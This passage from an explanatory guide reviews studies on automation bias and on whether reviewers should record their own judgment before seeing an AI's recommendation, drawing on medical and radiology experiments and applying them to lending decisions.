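Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half saw correct recommendations from a language model, and the others saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

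### Whether to judge first

One remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see any score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this along with two other ways of slowing people down, which were making them wait for the AI's advice and making them ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

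Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's output can anchor them to their own answer instead. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion, which is worrying if disagreement is supposed to prompt a closer look.

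The order may matter less if something makes people work through the disagreement. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested such a design with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each gave a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician went first, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The AI alone scored 90%, so its advice was worth following in either order, and the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen with a less accurate AI.

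Judging first makes most sense when reviewers have information the model lacks, as the hotline staff did, and when the model's errors are serious. If the loan officer also writes down a label before seeing the scorecard's or the model's, the lender can later compare all three with the outcomes and check whether the officer's changes of mind were improvements. When the officer has only the model's inputs, judging first mostly adds another source of error. It would be better to ask for a specific fact that the model lacks, such as a job loss last week, and to change the decision only if someone can verify that fact.
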